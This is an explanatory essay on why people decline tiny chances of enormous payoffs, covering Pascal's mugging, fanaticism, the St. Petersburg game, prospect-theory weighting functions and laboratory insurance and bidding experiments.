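# How people respond to tiny chances of enormous payoffs: the psychology of resistance to Pascalian reasoning

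## What a Pascalian offer is, and the different reasons for declining one

A Pascalian offer gives someone a very small chance of a very large gain, or of avoiding a very large loss, in exchange for a modest but certain sacrifice. A donor faces one when choosing between a charity that would certainly save a few lives and a research project that will almost certainly fail but could benefit trillions. The standard method of weighing risks often favours the remote chance, but philosophers suppose that most people would turn it down. Psychologists and economists have studied how people weigh small probabilities, how they react to large numbers, and how far they trust whoever quotes the odds. Any of these can lead someone to refuse, and some are better reasons for refusing than others.

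### From the wager to the mugging

Pascalian offers are named after Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century French mathematician, who argued that a person should wager on God's existence because the stake is finite and the reward, an eternity of happiness, is infinite. In the reconstruction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, any positive probability of an infinite reward, however small, gives the wager an infinite expected value, which no finite worldly loss can outweigh.

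Some critics of Pascal's wager doubt that an infinite reward makes sense, and others point out that many possible gods might reward incompatible conduct, so the infinities seem to cancel. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) avoids both objections by making the stakes finite. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Each added arrow makes the number vastly larger. 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents that many threes tall. 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still, but it is finite.

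Yudkowsky worried about an artificial intelligence that assigned probabilities strictly, giving higher ones to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. A few symbols can name a number as large as 3↑↑↑↑3, so the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks, and tiny differences between tiny probabilities would determine everything such a machine did. Yudkowsky thought a human being would "wave off the whole matter with a laugh", but he could not say exactly what justified doing so.

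Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks a fictional Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, an amount Pascal values at one happy day. The mugger claims magic powers and promises to repay him in extra days of happy life. Pascal puts the chance that the man has the powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. Pascal's expected gain is then 100 happy days, in exchange for a wallet worth one. He tries to blame the puzzle on the mathematics of infinity, but the mugger assures him that the powers are "strictly finite", and Pascal hands over the wallet.

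The recipe is general. If a person values the cost at c and gives the offer any probability p above zero, then a payoff larger than c divided by p makes the offer better in expectation, and c divided by p is always finite. Someone who names lower odds just hears a bigger promise. (This assumes that the odds stay put while the promise grows, which a sceptic need not grant.)

### Expected value, fanaticism and a coin game

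The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, gives an example called Long-Shot Utopia. A donor can give to an anti-malaria charity that will certainly save 1,000 happy lives, or fund research on a mythical substance that has a one in a billion billion (10⁻¹⁸) chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives and otherwise achieves nothing. If every life counts equally, the research has an expected value of 10⁻¹⁸ × 10²⁷ = 10⁹ (a billion) lives, a million times that of the charity.

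It will also almost certainly fail. If eight billion people each funded a separate project at those odds, the chance that any of them succeeded would be about eight in a billion. People often defend expected value by saying that gains and losses average out over many tries, but no realistic number of tries is enough here.

The principle behind the verdict for the research is called fanaticism. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value v, there is some finite V such that a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no upper limit on value has to accept this, because εV exceeds v whenever V is greater than v/ε. Wilkinson defends fanaticism, Barrett rejects it, and Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*,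 argues that rationality permits a range of attitudes.

A fanatic in this sense must agree that some number of lives would be enough at odds of 10⁻¹⁸, but that number can be larger than 10²⁷. So a person can turn down Long-Shot Utopia and still be a fanatic. To reject the principle, the person would have to keep refusing some gamble however large its payoff became, and a single choice can't show that.

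An older puzzle raises the same trouble with nothing more exotic than a coin. In the St. Petersburg game, which grew out of a problem that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713, a player flips a fair coin until it first lands heads. Heads on the first flip pays $2, on the second $4, on the third $8, and in general heads on flip n pays $2ⁿ. The chance that the first heads comes on flip n is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible ending adds exactly one dollar to the expected payoff:

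½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses that every actual prize is nonetheless finite, and three times in four the player wins $4 or less. Someone who went by expected payoff alone would pay any finite fee to play. The philosopher Ian Hacking, quoted in an older entry in the same encyclopedia, guessed that "few of us would pay even $25".

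### Reasons for saying no

Two people may refuse Long-Shot Utopia for very different reasons. One may think the stated probability is made up, while the other may fully believe it and still refuse.

One reason to decline is disbelief. Bostrom's Pascal shows it early in the dialogue, before any talk of magic. He gives one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would come back with ten times the money. When the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the money, Pascal thinks it much less likely that he would deliver, because he doubts the man has 20,000 livres. If trust falls as fast as the promise grows, a bigger promise doesn't make the offer any better. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a similar rule, which is described on the discussion site LessWrong. Only one person in N can be uniquely placed to decide the fate of N others, so the probability of any such claim should shrink in proportion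 to N. The EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, explains in its overview of replies that under this kind of penalty, adding more victims doesn't change the expected value of the mugger's proposal.

In the coin game, people can doubt that the bank could cover the largest payoffs. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called anyone who offers the game a liar, since no one has an indefinitely large bank. If the bank can pay at most 2²⁵ dollars, about $33.5 million, the first 25 flips contribute $25 and all later endings together contribute $1, so the game's expected value falls from infinity to $26. A person who refuses to pay more than that for this reason is still reasoning by expected value.

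Someone else may accept the odds but treat them as zero. Rounding to zero has had defenders since the eighteenth century. The French naturalist Buffon observed in 1777 that a healthy man of 56 disregards the chance of dying within the next 24 hours, which mortality tables put at about 1 in 10,000, and concluded that people may disregard any probability that small. Under his rule, only the first 13 flips of the coin game count, so the game is worth about $13. Barrett lists other proposed thresholds, from Condorcet's 1 in 144,768 to the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton's 1 in two quadrillion. The odds in Long-Shot Utopia fall below all of them. Such a rule is called probability discounting by philosophers who recommend it to rational agents. Whether people actually follow one is a separate question. If they do, the wording of a risk should affect their response, because the same risk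 can be described as 1 in 100 per century or 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, to use an example from the EA Forum.

Scope insensitivity means valuing a payoff nearly the same even when the number of people or things affected changes greatly, so that a trillion lives and 10²⁷ lives both seem like "an enormous number". A donor who reacts to every number above a million as if it were a million would see Long-Shot Utopia as a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of saving a million people, worth a trillionth of a life in expectation. This donor could weigh the probability correctly and still refuse.

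A person can also hold, on reflection, that further gains are worth less and less. Gabriel Cramér, a Swiss mathematician, wrote in 1728 that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If value rises with the square root of the prize, his version of the coin game, in which the prizes start at one coin, is worth about 2.9 coins. Daniel Bernoulli made a similar proposal in 1738, using a logarithm. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a weakness that Karl Menger identified in 1934. If the prizes grow fast enough to make up for their diminishing value, the expected value becomes infinite again, unless there is an upper limit on how much any prize can be worth to a person.

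A ceiling on value is harder to justify for lives than for money. Barrett argues that each additional happy life must be as valuable as the last, because valuing it differently would be morally arbitrary. Barrett tests the ceiling with a variant called Likely Utopia, where the research has a 0.9 chance of producing the 10²⁷ lives. Funding the research now seems plainly right, yet someone who accepts a ceiling and thinks the world is already close to it could still prefer the sure 1,000. If people readily switch to funding the research once the odds are good, a nearby ceiling was probably not why they refused before.

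Another reason for declining is risk aversion, a dislike of the gamble itself. The philosopher Lara Buchak models it by giving small probabilities less weight than their face value, for example by squaring them. The research in Long-Shot Utopia then counts as (10⁻¹⁸)² × 10²⁷, or a billionth of a life.

On offers of this simple form, though, squaring probabilities and taking square roots of payoffs lead to the same choices. The square-root donor takes the gamble when p × √V exceeds √v. Squaring both sides gives p² × V > v, which is the condition for the donor who squares probabilities. In Long-Shot Utopia, both would switch to funding the research only once the prize passed 10³⁹ lives. To distinguish the two donors, a researcher has to vary something else, such as the number of lives that will exist whatever the donor does. If 10²⁰ such lives are added, the square-root donor funds the research,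 because a sure 1,000 more lives would barely change the square root of the total, while the donor who squares probabilities still picks the charity.

People may also decline because they don't want to be exploited by the mugger. Yudkowsky wondered whether he had an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments that "anyone could make". A commenter under his post explained that a person who lets infinitesimal threats decide everything will obey anybody who names a big enough number, and that others will find out. Refusing for this reason is a policy for dealing with people who make demands, and it may involve no view about small probabilities at all. It applies to the threat and the trade but hardly to Long-Shot Utopia, where no one is trying to extort anything. For that reason alone, the near-universal urge to keep one's wallet is poor evidence about how people would treat a long-shot charity.

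### Telling the reasons apart

Three changes to an offer help separate these motives: backing the stated odds with a guarantee the person trusts, multiplying the payoff, and raising the probability step by step. The table shows the responses expected from a person with only one of these motives. Willingness to pay is the most a person says or shows they would pay for something.

| Reason for refusing | Trusted guarantee of the odds | Larger payoff, same stated odds | Higher probability in steps, same payoff |
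|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief in the offer or its odds | Refusal disappears if the expected value is high enough | Little effect, or firmer refusal, because bigger promises sound less credible | Willingness to pay follows the odds the person believes, whatever the stated ones |
| Rounding to zero | Refusal continues | No effect at any size | Willingness to pay stays at zero, then jumps at a threshold |
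| Scope insensitivity | Refusal continues | Almost no effect | Willingness to pay rises smoothly, from a level far too low for the numbers |
| Diminishing value of further gains | Refusal continues | Acceptance eventually, unless value has a ceiling | Smooth rise; with a ceiling close by, possible refusal even at high odds |
| Aversion to risk | Refusal continues | Acceptance eventually, if probabilities keep some weight | Smooth rise, with reluctance lasting into everyday odds such as one in two |
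| Unwillingness to be exploited | Refusal may continue while the person asking stands to profit | No effect, or more suspicion | Little effect while the request looks like extortion |

A trusted guarantee is the hardest of the three changes to arrange. An experimenter can state that the odds are one in a billion billion, but participants may substitute their own odds, and no laboratory can deliver 10²⁷ lives. So even when the odds are stated, participants may refuse because they don't believe the offer.

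A series of linked choices is more informative than one extreme choice. The online essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes such a series. Charity A saves one person for certain. Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, Charity C a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000, and so on in tenfold steps down to Charity Z, with a 10⁻²⁶ chance of saving 10²⁷. From B onward, every charity saves ten people in expectation, so someone who maximises expected value and believes the stated odds prefers each of them to A.

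Other people switch to the sure life at different points. A follower of Buffon's rule prefers B and C to the sure life but switches at D, where the odds reach 1 in 10,000. The donor who treats every large number as a million prefers the charities through E, is indifferent at F and chooses the sure life from G onward. The square-root donor rejects even B, which scores 0.01 × √1,000, about 0.3, against 1 for the sure life. All three would choose the sure life over Charity Z, so asking only about Z would not distinguish them.

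### Two opposite ways of ignoring a probability

People can "ignore probability" in two ways, with opposite effects. Someone who rounds to zero treats a remote event as impossible and so declines the offer. Someone who shows probability neglect responds to the outcome with little regard to how likely it is. A remote chance can then influence them almost as much as a substantial one, so they tend to accept the offer, or to pay a great deal to avoid a very unlikely disaster.

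In Long-Shot Utopia, a donor who rounds the chance to zero gives the 10²⁷ lives no weight. A donor who neglects the odds and reacts as if the chance were 1 in 100 gives the research an expected value of 10²⁵ lives, ten million billion times its true figure. The two habits are easy to confuse because neither donor responds when the odds change from one in a billion to one in a million. The first donor's reaction stays at zero, while the second's stays high.

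Wilkinson cites several findings as evidence that intuitions about improbable events are unreliable, but the findings don't all show the same kind of error. In one study, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. In another, many respondents rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In both cases, people seem to have rounded the probability down to zero. Jurors, however, were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. This shows only that the difference in rates didn't affect how often they convicted. They may have treated the risk of error as zero, or they may have assumed the same worrying level of risk whatever the figure.

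Anyone who wants to dismiss the refusal of Pascalian offers as confusion about small probabilities needs to know which habit is causing it. Correcting a person's tendency to round small probabilities to zero would make Long-Shot Utopia more tempting, whereas correcting probability neglect would make it less tempting.

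## Mathematical models of how people weigh small chances

Prospect theory, the best-known psychological model of risky choice, allowed for both habits when Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979. Their 1992 revision left out the step in which people round small chances to zero. Taken at face value, the revised formulas predict that people will eagerly accept Long-Shot Utopia.

### Editing and evaluation

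In the 1979 theory, a person first edits a gamble into a simpler form, which can include discarding very unlikely outcomes. The person then evaluates each option by multiplying the value of each remaining outcome by a decision weight and adding up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. The weight depends on the outcome's probability but need not equal it. For example, Kahneman and Tversky expected people playing Russian roulette to pay much more to remove the only bullet from the gun than to go from four bullets to three, although each change lowers the chance of death by one in six.

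The two stages treat a remote chance in opposite ways. Kahneman and Tversky wrote that "highly unlikely events are either ignored or overweighted" (quoted in al-Nowaihi and Dhami 2010, *Probability Weighting Functions*). They drew the curve of decision weights with a break at each end and suggested that there may be a smallest nonzero weight a person can give an event. If that weight were one in a thousand, a donor would treat the 10⁻¹⁸ chance in Long-Shot Utopia either as zero or as one in a thousand. The theory doesn't predict which, so it is compatible with both refusing and accepting.

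An online shopping experiment suggests how such an all-or-nothing pattern could arise. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, Cao and Scheibehenne (2025) showed people a chart of a product's star ratings, let them look up the scores of 10 or 20 individual reviews, and paid a bonus for accurate estimates of the average score. Participants spent 11–12% of their lookups on a star rating that made up 1% of the reviews. Cao and Scheibehenne interpret this as a bias towards rare outcomes that may cause some overweighting. But part of it may be arithmetic. Someone with ten lookups must spend either none or at least a tenth of them on a given rating, so anyone who looks at a 1% outcome at all over-samples it.

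Kahneman and Tversky dropped the editing stage because of a different problem. A model that weights each probability separately can favour an option that is plainly worse. For example, the choice might be between a sure $100 and a coin flip that pays $100 or $101. If each side of the coin gets a weight of 0.42, the weights add up to only 0.84, so the flip scores below the sure $100 even though it can never pay less. Kahneman and Tversky had handled such cases by assuming that people discard obviously inferior options while editing. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) instead adopted a method from the economist John Quiggin, which transforms the chance of getting at least a given amount and weights each outcome by the difference between two transformed chances.

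This method needs a continuous curve, so Tversky and Kahneman had to remove the breaks at the ends, as al-Nowaihi and Dhami explain. They still warned in the text that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them altogether, but the formula covers only the overweighting. For ordinary gambles the change matters little. *Composition rules in original and cumulative prospect theory* (2022) reports that both versions predict the cash people will accept in place of a three-outcome gamble very well, though the new version's predictions are slightly too low and the old one's slightly too high.

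### Two weighting functions

A probability weighting function turns a stated probability p into the weight that a person's choices give it. The 1992 function is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

For gains, the median estimate of the weighting exponent γ was 0.61. When the probability p is tiny, the denominator of the weighting function is almost exactly 1, so the weight is close to p^0.61. The model also raises each gain to the power α, the value exponent, which Tversky and Kahneman estimated at 0.88, so doubling a prize multiplies its subjective value by about 1.84.

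Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived another curve from a set of axioms about choice:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^a), with a between 0 and 1

Prelec's one-parameter weighting function overweights every probability below 1/e, or about 0.37, and underweights every probability above that. Stott (2006) fitted 256 combinations of value functions, weighting functions and rules for random error to experimental choices. The best combination used a power function for value and Prelec's one-parameter function for weighting.

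The table compares the two curves, with the exponent in Prelec's function set at 0.65.

| Stated probability | Weight, 1992 function | Weight, Prelec's function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0036 | 0.014 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0002 | 0.004 |
| 1 in a billion billion (10⁻¹⁸) | 1.05 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |

The 1992 function weights a one-in-a-million chance at about 220 times its actual probability, and Prelec's weights it at about 4,000 times. For a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, the multiples are about ten million and 13 trillion. They grow without limit as the probability shrinks, which al-Nowaihi and Dhami find is true of all the standard weighting functions.

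The two curves almost coincide at 1 in 20 but differ by a factor of more than a million at 10⁻¹⁸. Even changing the exponent in Prelec's function from 0.65 to 0.5 raises the weight of the 10⁻¹⁸ chance more than 100-fold, to 0.0016. So formulas that fit the same experiments equally well can give very different weights to the tiny chance in a Pascalian offer.

The experiments tested only much larger chances. Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students, paid each a flat $25, and had them choose on a computer between gambles and lists of sure amounts. The largest prize was $400 and the smallest chance was 1 in 100. The median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10, five times its expected value, and a 5% chance of $100 at $14, nearly three times its expected value. The overweighting is therefore real within that range. But Tversky and Kahneman endorsed the formula only for probabilities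 between 0.05 and 0.95, and 10⁻¹⁸ is sixteen powers of ten below the smallest chance they tested.

Marchiori and Aharon (2015), in *Toward a general theoretical framework for judgment and decision-making*, note that people tend to overweight rare events when they are told the odds and choose only once, and to underweight them when they choose repeatedly and get feedback. Long-Shot Utopia is a choice of the first kind, so people would overweight the chance of success if the usual pattern held at such odds.

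### What the model predicts for Long-Shot Utopia

Long-Shot Utopia sets a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of 10²⁷ lives against a sure 1,000. If the 1992 model treats lives as it treats dollars, the two options score as follows:

Research: (10⁻¹⁸)^0.61 × (10²⁷)^0.88 = 10^12.78

Charity: 1,000^0.88 = 10^2.64

In this model, the research is worth about 10¹⁰ times as much as the alternative, compared with 10⁶ times under plain expected value. The value exponent alone would cut the advantage from a million to about 1,300, but overweighting the small probability multiplies it by ten million. A donor who followed the model would turn down a guarantee of saving any number of lives below about 330 trillion to take this one chance, whose expected value is a billion lives. With Prelec's weights, the factor rises to about 10¹⁶.

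These numbers are extrapolations, not forecasts of what donors would do, but they show that the evaluation stage, with its standard exponents, can't explain why anyone refuses. The best-documented distortion of small probabilities pushes people towards accepting, although critics of refusal sometimes attribute it to a general difficulty with small probabilities.

Blavatskyy's *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* tabulates estimates of the two exponents from eight studies. Under the 1992 formula, the research beats the charity only if the weighting exponent is less than four-thirds of the value exponent. The estimates from two of the studies don't meet this condition. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho's estimates, 0.37 for value and 0.56 for weighting, favour the charity by a factor of about 16. George Wu and Richard Gonzalez's estimates, 0.52 and 0.71, favour it by a factor of two.

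In both cases, people refuse because huge gains add too little value to make up for the low probability, even though that probability is overweighted. The effect also occurs at less remote chances. With Camerer and Ho's exponents, a person would rather save one life for certain than take a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The prediction depends on the probability-weighting curve. If Prelec's function replaces the 1992 one while the value exponent stays at 0.37, the research again has the higher value, by a factor of about 10,000.

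### Why the coin game becomes infinitely valuable again

Cramér and Daniel Bernoulli made the St. Petersburg game finite by letting the value of money rise more slowly than its amount. Overweighting small chances can undo their solution. The game pays 2ⁿ dollars if the first heads comes on flip n. In the 1992 model, the weight of that outcome is the transformed chance of winning at least 2ⁿ minus the transformed chance of winning more:

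w(2^(1−n)) − w(2^(−n))

Blavatskyy replaces w(p) with p^γ, which is accurate for small chances. Multiplying the weight by the value of the prize, 2^(αn), gives each outcome's contribution:

(2^γ − 1) × 2^((α−γ)n)

The power of 2 contains α − γ, so the contributions shrink by a constant proportion and have a finite sum if α is below γ, but grow if α is above it. With α = 0.88 and γ = 0.61, each contribution is about 21% larger than the one before, and the total is infinite. Six of the eight studies in Blavatskyy's table have α above γ. With Prelec's function, which Stott found to fit best, the game has infinite value for any positive value exponent, because the weights shrink more slowly than any fixed power of p.

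A limit on the bank's funds helps less here than it did with expected value. A cap of 2²⁵ dollars brought the expected value down to $26, but under the 1992 model the capped game is still worth about $1,000, roughly forty times the amount Hacking guessed few people would pay.

Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that cumulative prospect theory can assign infinite value even to games with a finite expected value. The economist Kenneth Arrow had shown that this cannot happen in ordinary expected utility theory if each extra dollar is worth no more to a person than the last. For example, if the coin game pays 1.8ⁿ dollars instead of 2ⁿ, its expected value is $9, but its value in the 1992 model is infinite because each successive outcome contributes about 10% more than the one before. Rieger and Wang attribute this to the weighting function,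 which becomes infinitely steep as probabilities approach 0 or 1.

### Repairs to the model

One fix is to require the weighting exponent to exceed the value exponent, which gives the coin game a finite value. But most published estimates don't meet this requirement, and Blavatskyy doubts that a model restricted in this way would still describe choices better than competing models.

Rieger and Wang propose a weighting function with a finite slope at zero. In its simplest form it is

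w(p) = (4 − 4b)p³ − (6 − 6b)p² + (3 − 2b)p, with b between 0 and 1

For tiny chances only the last term matters, so the function never weights a chance at more than three times its actual probability. This limit makes the value of the coin game finite for any value exponent below 1. But it fits poorly with the behaviour the theory was meant to describe, because Tversky and Kahneman's median student valued a 1% chance of $200 at five times its expected value. The function also doesn't explain why people refuse long shots. With a value exponent of 0.88, the research in Long-Shot Utopia still comes out 1,300 to 4,000 times better than the charity.

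al-Nowaihi and Dhami's *Composite Prospect Theory* (2010) brings back the neglect of very remote chances without bringing back a separate editing stage. The composite weighting function joins three stretches of Prelec's curve. The middle stretch overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones in the usual way. In the lowest stretch, the exponent is greater than 1, which bends the curve down so sharply that the ratio of weight to probability falls towards zero. The highest stretch does the reverse, treating near-certainties as almost certain.

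Suppose, for illustration, that the exponent is 0.65 in the middle stretch and 2 in the lowest one, and that the two stretches meet at 1 in 10,000. A one-in-a-million chance then gets a weight of about 0.00007, which is still about 70 times the actual probability. Chances below about 1 in 500 million are underweighted. At 10⁻¹⁸ the weight is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and the charity is valued about 10¹⁶ times as highly as the research. The same person could therefore buy lottery tickets and turn down Long-Shot Utopia.

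A bigger promise would still persuade someone who follows the composite function. The weight at a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is minute but above zero, so a payoff of about 2 × 10⁴⁵ lives would be enough, and Yudkowsky's mugger can promise far more. Unless there is also a limit on value, this person is still a fanatic, but only very large payoffs will persuade them.

The evidence that al-Nowaihi and Dhami offer for ignoring remote risks comes largely from everyday behaviour. Before 1985, only 10–20% of American motorists wore seat belts voluntarily. Running red lights saves drivers a minute at most and causes an estimated 260,000 accidents a year in the United States. But these drivers aren't told the odds. They may think that accidents happen only to worse drivers, in which case they believe the probability is lower and may weigh it normally. Participants in insurance experiments are told the odds,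 and their bids tend to form two clusters, one near zero and one well above the expected loss. A single curve can describe one cluster or the average of both, but not both groups of people.

A limit on value works differently. Rieger and Wang show that the 1992 model gives every gamble a finite value if no gain can be worth more than some fixed amount. Suppose a donor counts any gain above 10¹⁵ lives as if it were 10¹⁵. With the 1992 weights, the research then scores about 170 and the charity about 440, so the donor refuses, and no larger promise makes any difference. (With Prelec's weights, the ceiling would have to be below about 360 million lives.)

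This ceiling also avoids Barrett's objection from Likely Utopia, a case in which the research has a 0.9 chance of success. Barrett objected to a ceiling on the total value of the world, which the world might already be close to reaching. Prospect theory measures gains from a person's current position, so a 0.9 chance of a gain worth 10¹⁵ lives easily beats a sure gain of 1,000 lives. However, the donor has to regard 10¹⁵ lives and 10²⁷ lives as equally good, which is hard to distinguish from scope insensitivity.

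The remaining repair is to bring back editing in its crudest form, by ignoring all chances below a cut-off. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 is an early psychological example, based on a risk that healthy people disregard. The 1992 function weights a 1-in-10,000 chance at 36 times its actual probability. Buffon's threshold and the function could both describe the same person only if the weight dropped abruptly to zero at some point. If that person ignores every flip after the thirteenth and applies the 1992 formulas to the rest, the coin game is worth about $60, which is finite but still well above the $13 that Buffon's rule gives with undistorted probabilities.

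The result also depends on how the person groups the outcomes. The chance that the first heads comes on flip 14 is 1 in 16,384, which is below Buffon's threshold, but the chance that it comes on flip 14 or later is 1 in 8,192, which is above it. Someone who thinks of all the long runs together would count them, so a cut-off model needs an assumption about how people group outcomes before it can predict anything.

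The models make different predictions about a linked series of charities. Charity A saves one person for certain, Charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and each charity after B has a tenth of the previous one's chance of saving ten times as many. In the 1992 model, every step from B to Z makes the gamble about 1.9 times as attractive, so nobody switches to Charity A. With the composite function above, the gamble is most attractive around Charity D, and the person switches to A at Charity I, which has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving ten billion people. The donor with a ceiling of 10¹⁵ lives and the 1992 weights switches at Charity V, where the chance is 10⁻²². A follower of Buffon's rule switches at D. All of these switches happen at odds of 1 in 10,000 or less, while the longest odds that Tversky and Kahneman's students faced were 1 in 100.

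## Experiments and field data on insurance, lotteries and gambles

In the 1980s, students at the University of Colorado bid real money for insurance against a 1% risk. Some bid nothing and others bid several times the expected loss, and prospect theory had allowed for both responses. *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reported the results. *Risk Communication for Superfund Sites* (McClelland, Schulze and colleagues, 1987) had already described the experiments in detail for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which was struggling to explain small risks to people living near toxic waste sites.

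### Bidding against a 1% risk

Eight students took part in each session, and each started with $10 when the risks were low. An experimenter showed them 100 poker chips, some red and some white, put the chips in a bag and drew one. A white chip earned everyone $1, and a red chip cost anyone without insurance $4. Before every draw, the students bid for four insurance policies. The four highest bidders each got one and paid the fifth-highest bid. Since their own bids never set the price they paid, students had nothing to gain by bidding less than the insurance was worth to them.

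When the chance of a red chip was 20% or more, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1%, the expected loss was 4 cents, but the average bid was about 10 cents. More than a quarter of those bids were zero, and the rest averaged about 13 cents.

The second experiment raised the loss to $40, kept the risk at 1% and used 48 new students. The most common bid was $1, two and a half times the expected loss of 40 cents, and the second most common was zero. This split lasted through all 50 rounds.

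Participants bid for insurance against a 1% chance of losing $4 or $40 of money that the experimenters had mostly supplied, and most bids were above zero. Later summaries, including Wilkinson's, instead describe people who would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

A zero bid is also hard to interpret when the stakes are this small. Ignoring the $4 risk cost a student 4 cents a round on average, which may not have been worth thinking about. Students also liked round numbers, so someone who valued the insurance at 2 cents might well have typed zero. The $40 experiment helps, because a few students bid 10 or 25 cents while the cluster at zero remained. But the price in that auction soon settled at around $1, so a student who valued the insurance at 40 cents lost nothing by bidding zero, since a 40-cent bid would not have won it either.

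McClelland and colleagues explain the split by two mental steps. People first decide whether a risk deserves any attention, and those who dismiss it bid zero. The others start from the full loss and adjust downwards, but they stop a little too soon. In the $4 experiment the average positive bidder fell short by 2.3% of the distance between the full loss and the expected loss. At a 1% risk that distance is $3.96, so the error is about 9 cents on a correct answer of 4 cents. For a chance p of losing an amount L, the fitted formulas are

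Share of bids above zero = 0.936 − 0.002/p

Average positive bid = 1.1pL + 0.023(1 − p)L

Each formula is based on six probabilities, all at least 1%, so neither can predict what people do at far longer odds. Extrapolated to smaller risks, the two formulas imply opposite responses. The share of people who bid anything falls to zero at about 1 in 470, which amounts to rounding the probability down to zero. The average positive bid never drops below 2.3% of the loss, however remote the risk, which implies probability neglect. Someone who took a one-in-a-million chance of losing $40 seriously would pay about 92 cents to avoid it, or 23,000 times the expected loss.

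Ordinary risk aversion can't explain the high bids. Under a common formula (constant absolute risk aversion), a student cautious enough to pay 10 cents to insure against the $4 loss would pay more than $20 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $40. But in the $40 experiment, average bids started at about $2 and then fell.

Training may matter more. McClelland and colleagues mention a similar experiment by Colin Camerer and Howard Kunreuther in which insurance prices stayed near the expected loss even at low probabilities. The participants were finance and decision science students at the Wharton School, who already knew what an expected value was.

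Bids also depended heavily on how the experimenters packaged the risk. They told some students that the chance of a loss was 1% per round and about 22% over 25 rounds, and offered them a single policy for all 25. These students bid 86% of the expected loss on average. Others, who faced the same risk but bid round by round, offered a total of 6.5 times the expected loss. Splitting the risk into rounds thus raised total bids more than sevenfold, whereas it should have lowered them if people mainly rounded small chances down to zero.

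### Larger losses and hypothetical losses

An older set of laboratory studies seems to show people ignoring small risks more consistently. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, found that people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. A risk-averse buyer should do the reverse. For example, insurance against a 1 in 4 chance of losing $4 and insurance against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $1,000 are each worth $1 in expectation, but only the second protects against a serious loss.

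Slovic and colleagues discuss two explanations. People may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold. Or each further dollar lost may hurt less than the one before, so that losing $1,000 feels much less than 250 times as bad as losing $4. In the second case, people weigh the probability correctly, and any mistake they make is about the size of the loss. We can't tell from the purchases alone which explanation applies.

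The early insurance studies also give little information about how strongly people felt. According to McClelland and colleagues, these studies asked about imaginary losses, some as large as $100,000, and offered insurance at a fixed price equal to the expected loss. If attitudes form two clusters, that price falls between them, so the number of buyers shows only how many people are in each. Theil reports in *To Insure or not to Insure* that later studies found a somewhat weaker effect.

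Hypothetical questions distort answers too. In the Colorado experiments, students facing risks of 1% and 10% made hypothetical bids about twice as high as their later bids with real money. The word "insurance" may also distort answers. *Exaggerated Risk* cites several studies in which people were more averse to risk when a choice was presented as insurance than when the same choice was presented as a gamble.

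At least one experiment combined real money with larger losses and smaller chances. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports that many participants would pay nothing for insurance, while many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. The split therefore doesn't occur only when people play for $4. When the odds were vague rather than exact, fewer people offered nothing, and the rest offered more. Pascalian offers nearly always come with vague odds. The insurance results suggest that vagueness alone makes people pay more for safety, though it could affect their response to a promised gain differently.

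### What people bid in the coin game

The most direct laboratory evidence on small chances of large gains comes from people bidding to play the St. Petersburg game. In *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox*, Hayden and Platt (2009) used a version whose prizes start at $1. Each prize is half the corresponding prize in the game that Hacking guessed few people would pay $25 to play.

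Twenty students at Duke University bid to play a real game. They had received $5 or $10 a week earlier, so that the money would feel like their own. Their median bid was $1.75. Another 220 people, most of them readers of the *New York Times*, said what they would pay to play a hypothetical game, and their median was $1.50. The highest bid was $50,000, but 31% offered exactly $1 and another 18% offered less.

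Those low bids are odd, because the game always pays at least $1. Nearly half of the respondents offered no more than the amount they were certain to get back. Someone who offers 50 cents for a guaranteed dollar is not expressing a view about small probabilities. Bargaining habits, dislike of gambling or plain confusion must account for part of the result. (The students who played for real did state the chances of each prize correctly when Hayden and Platt asked them.)

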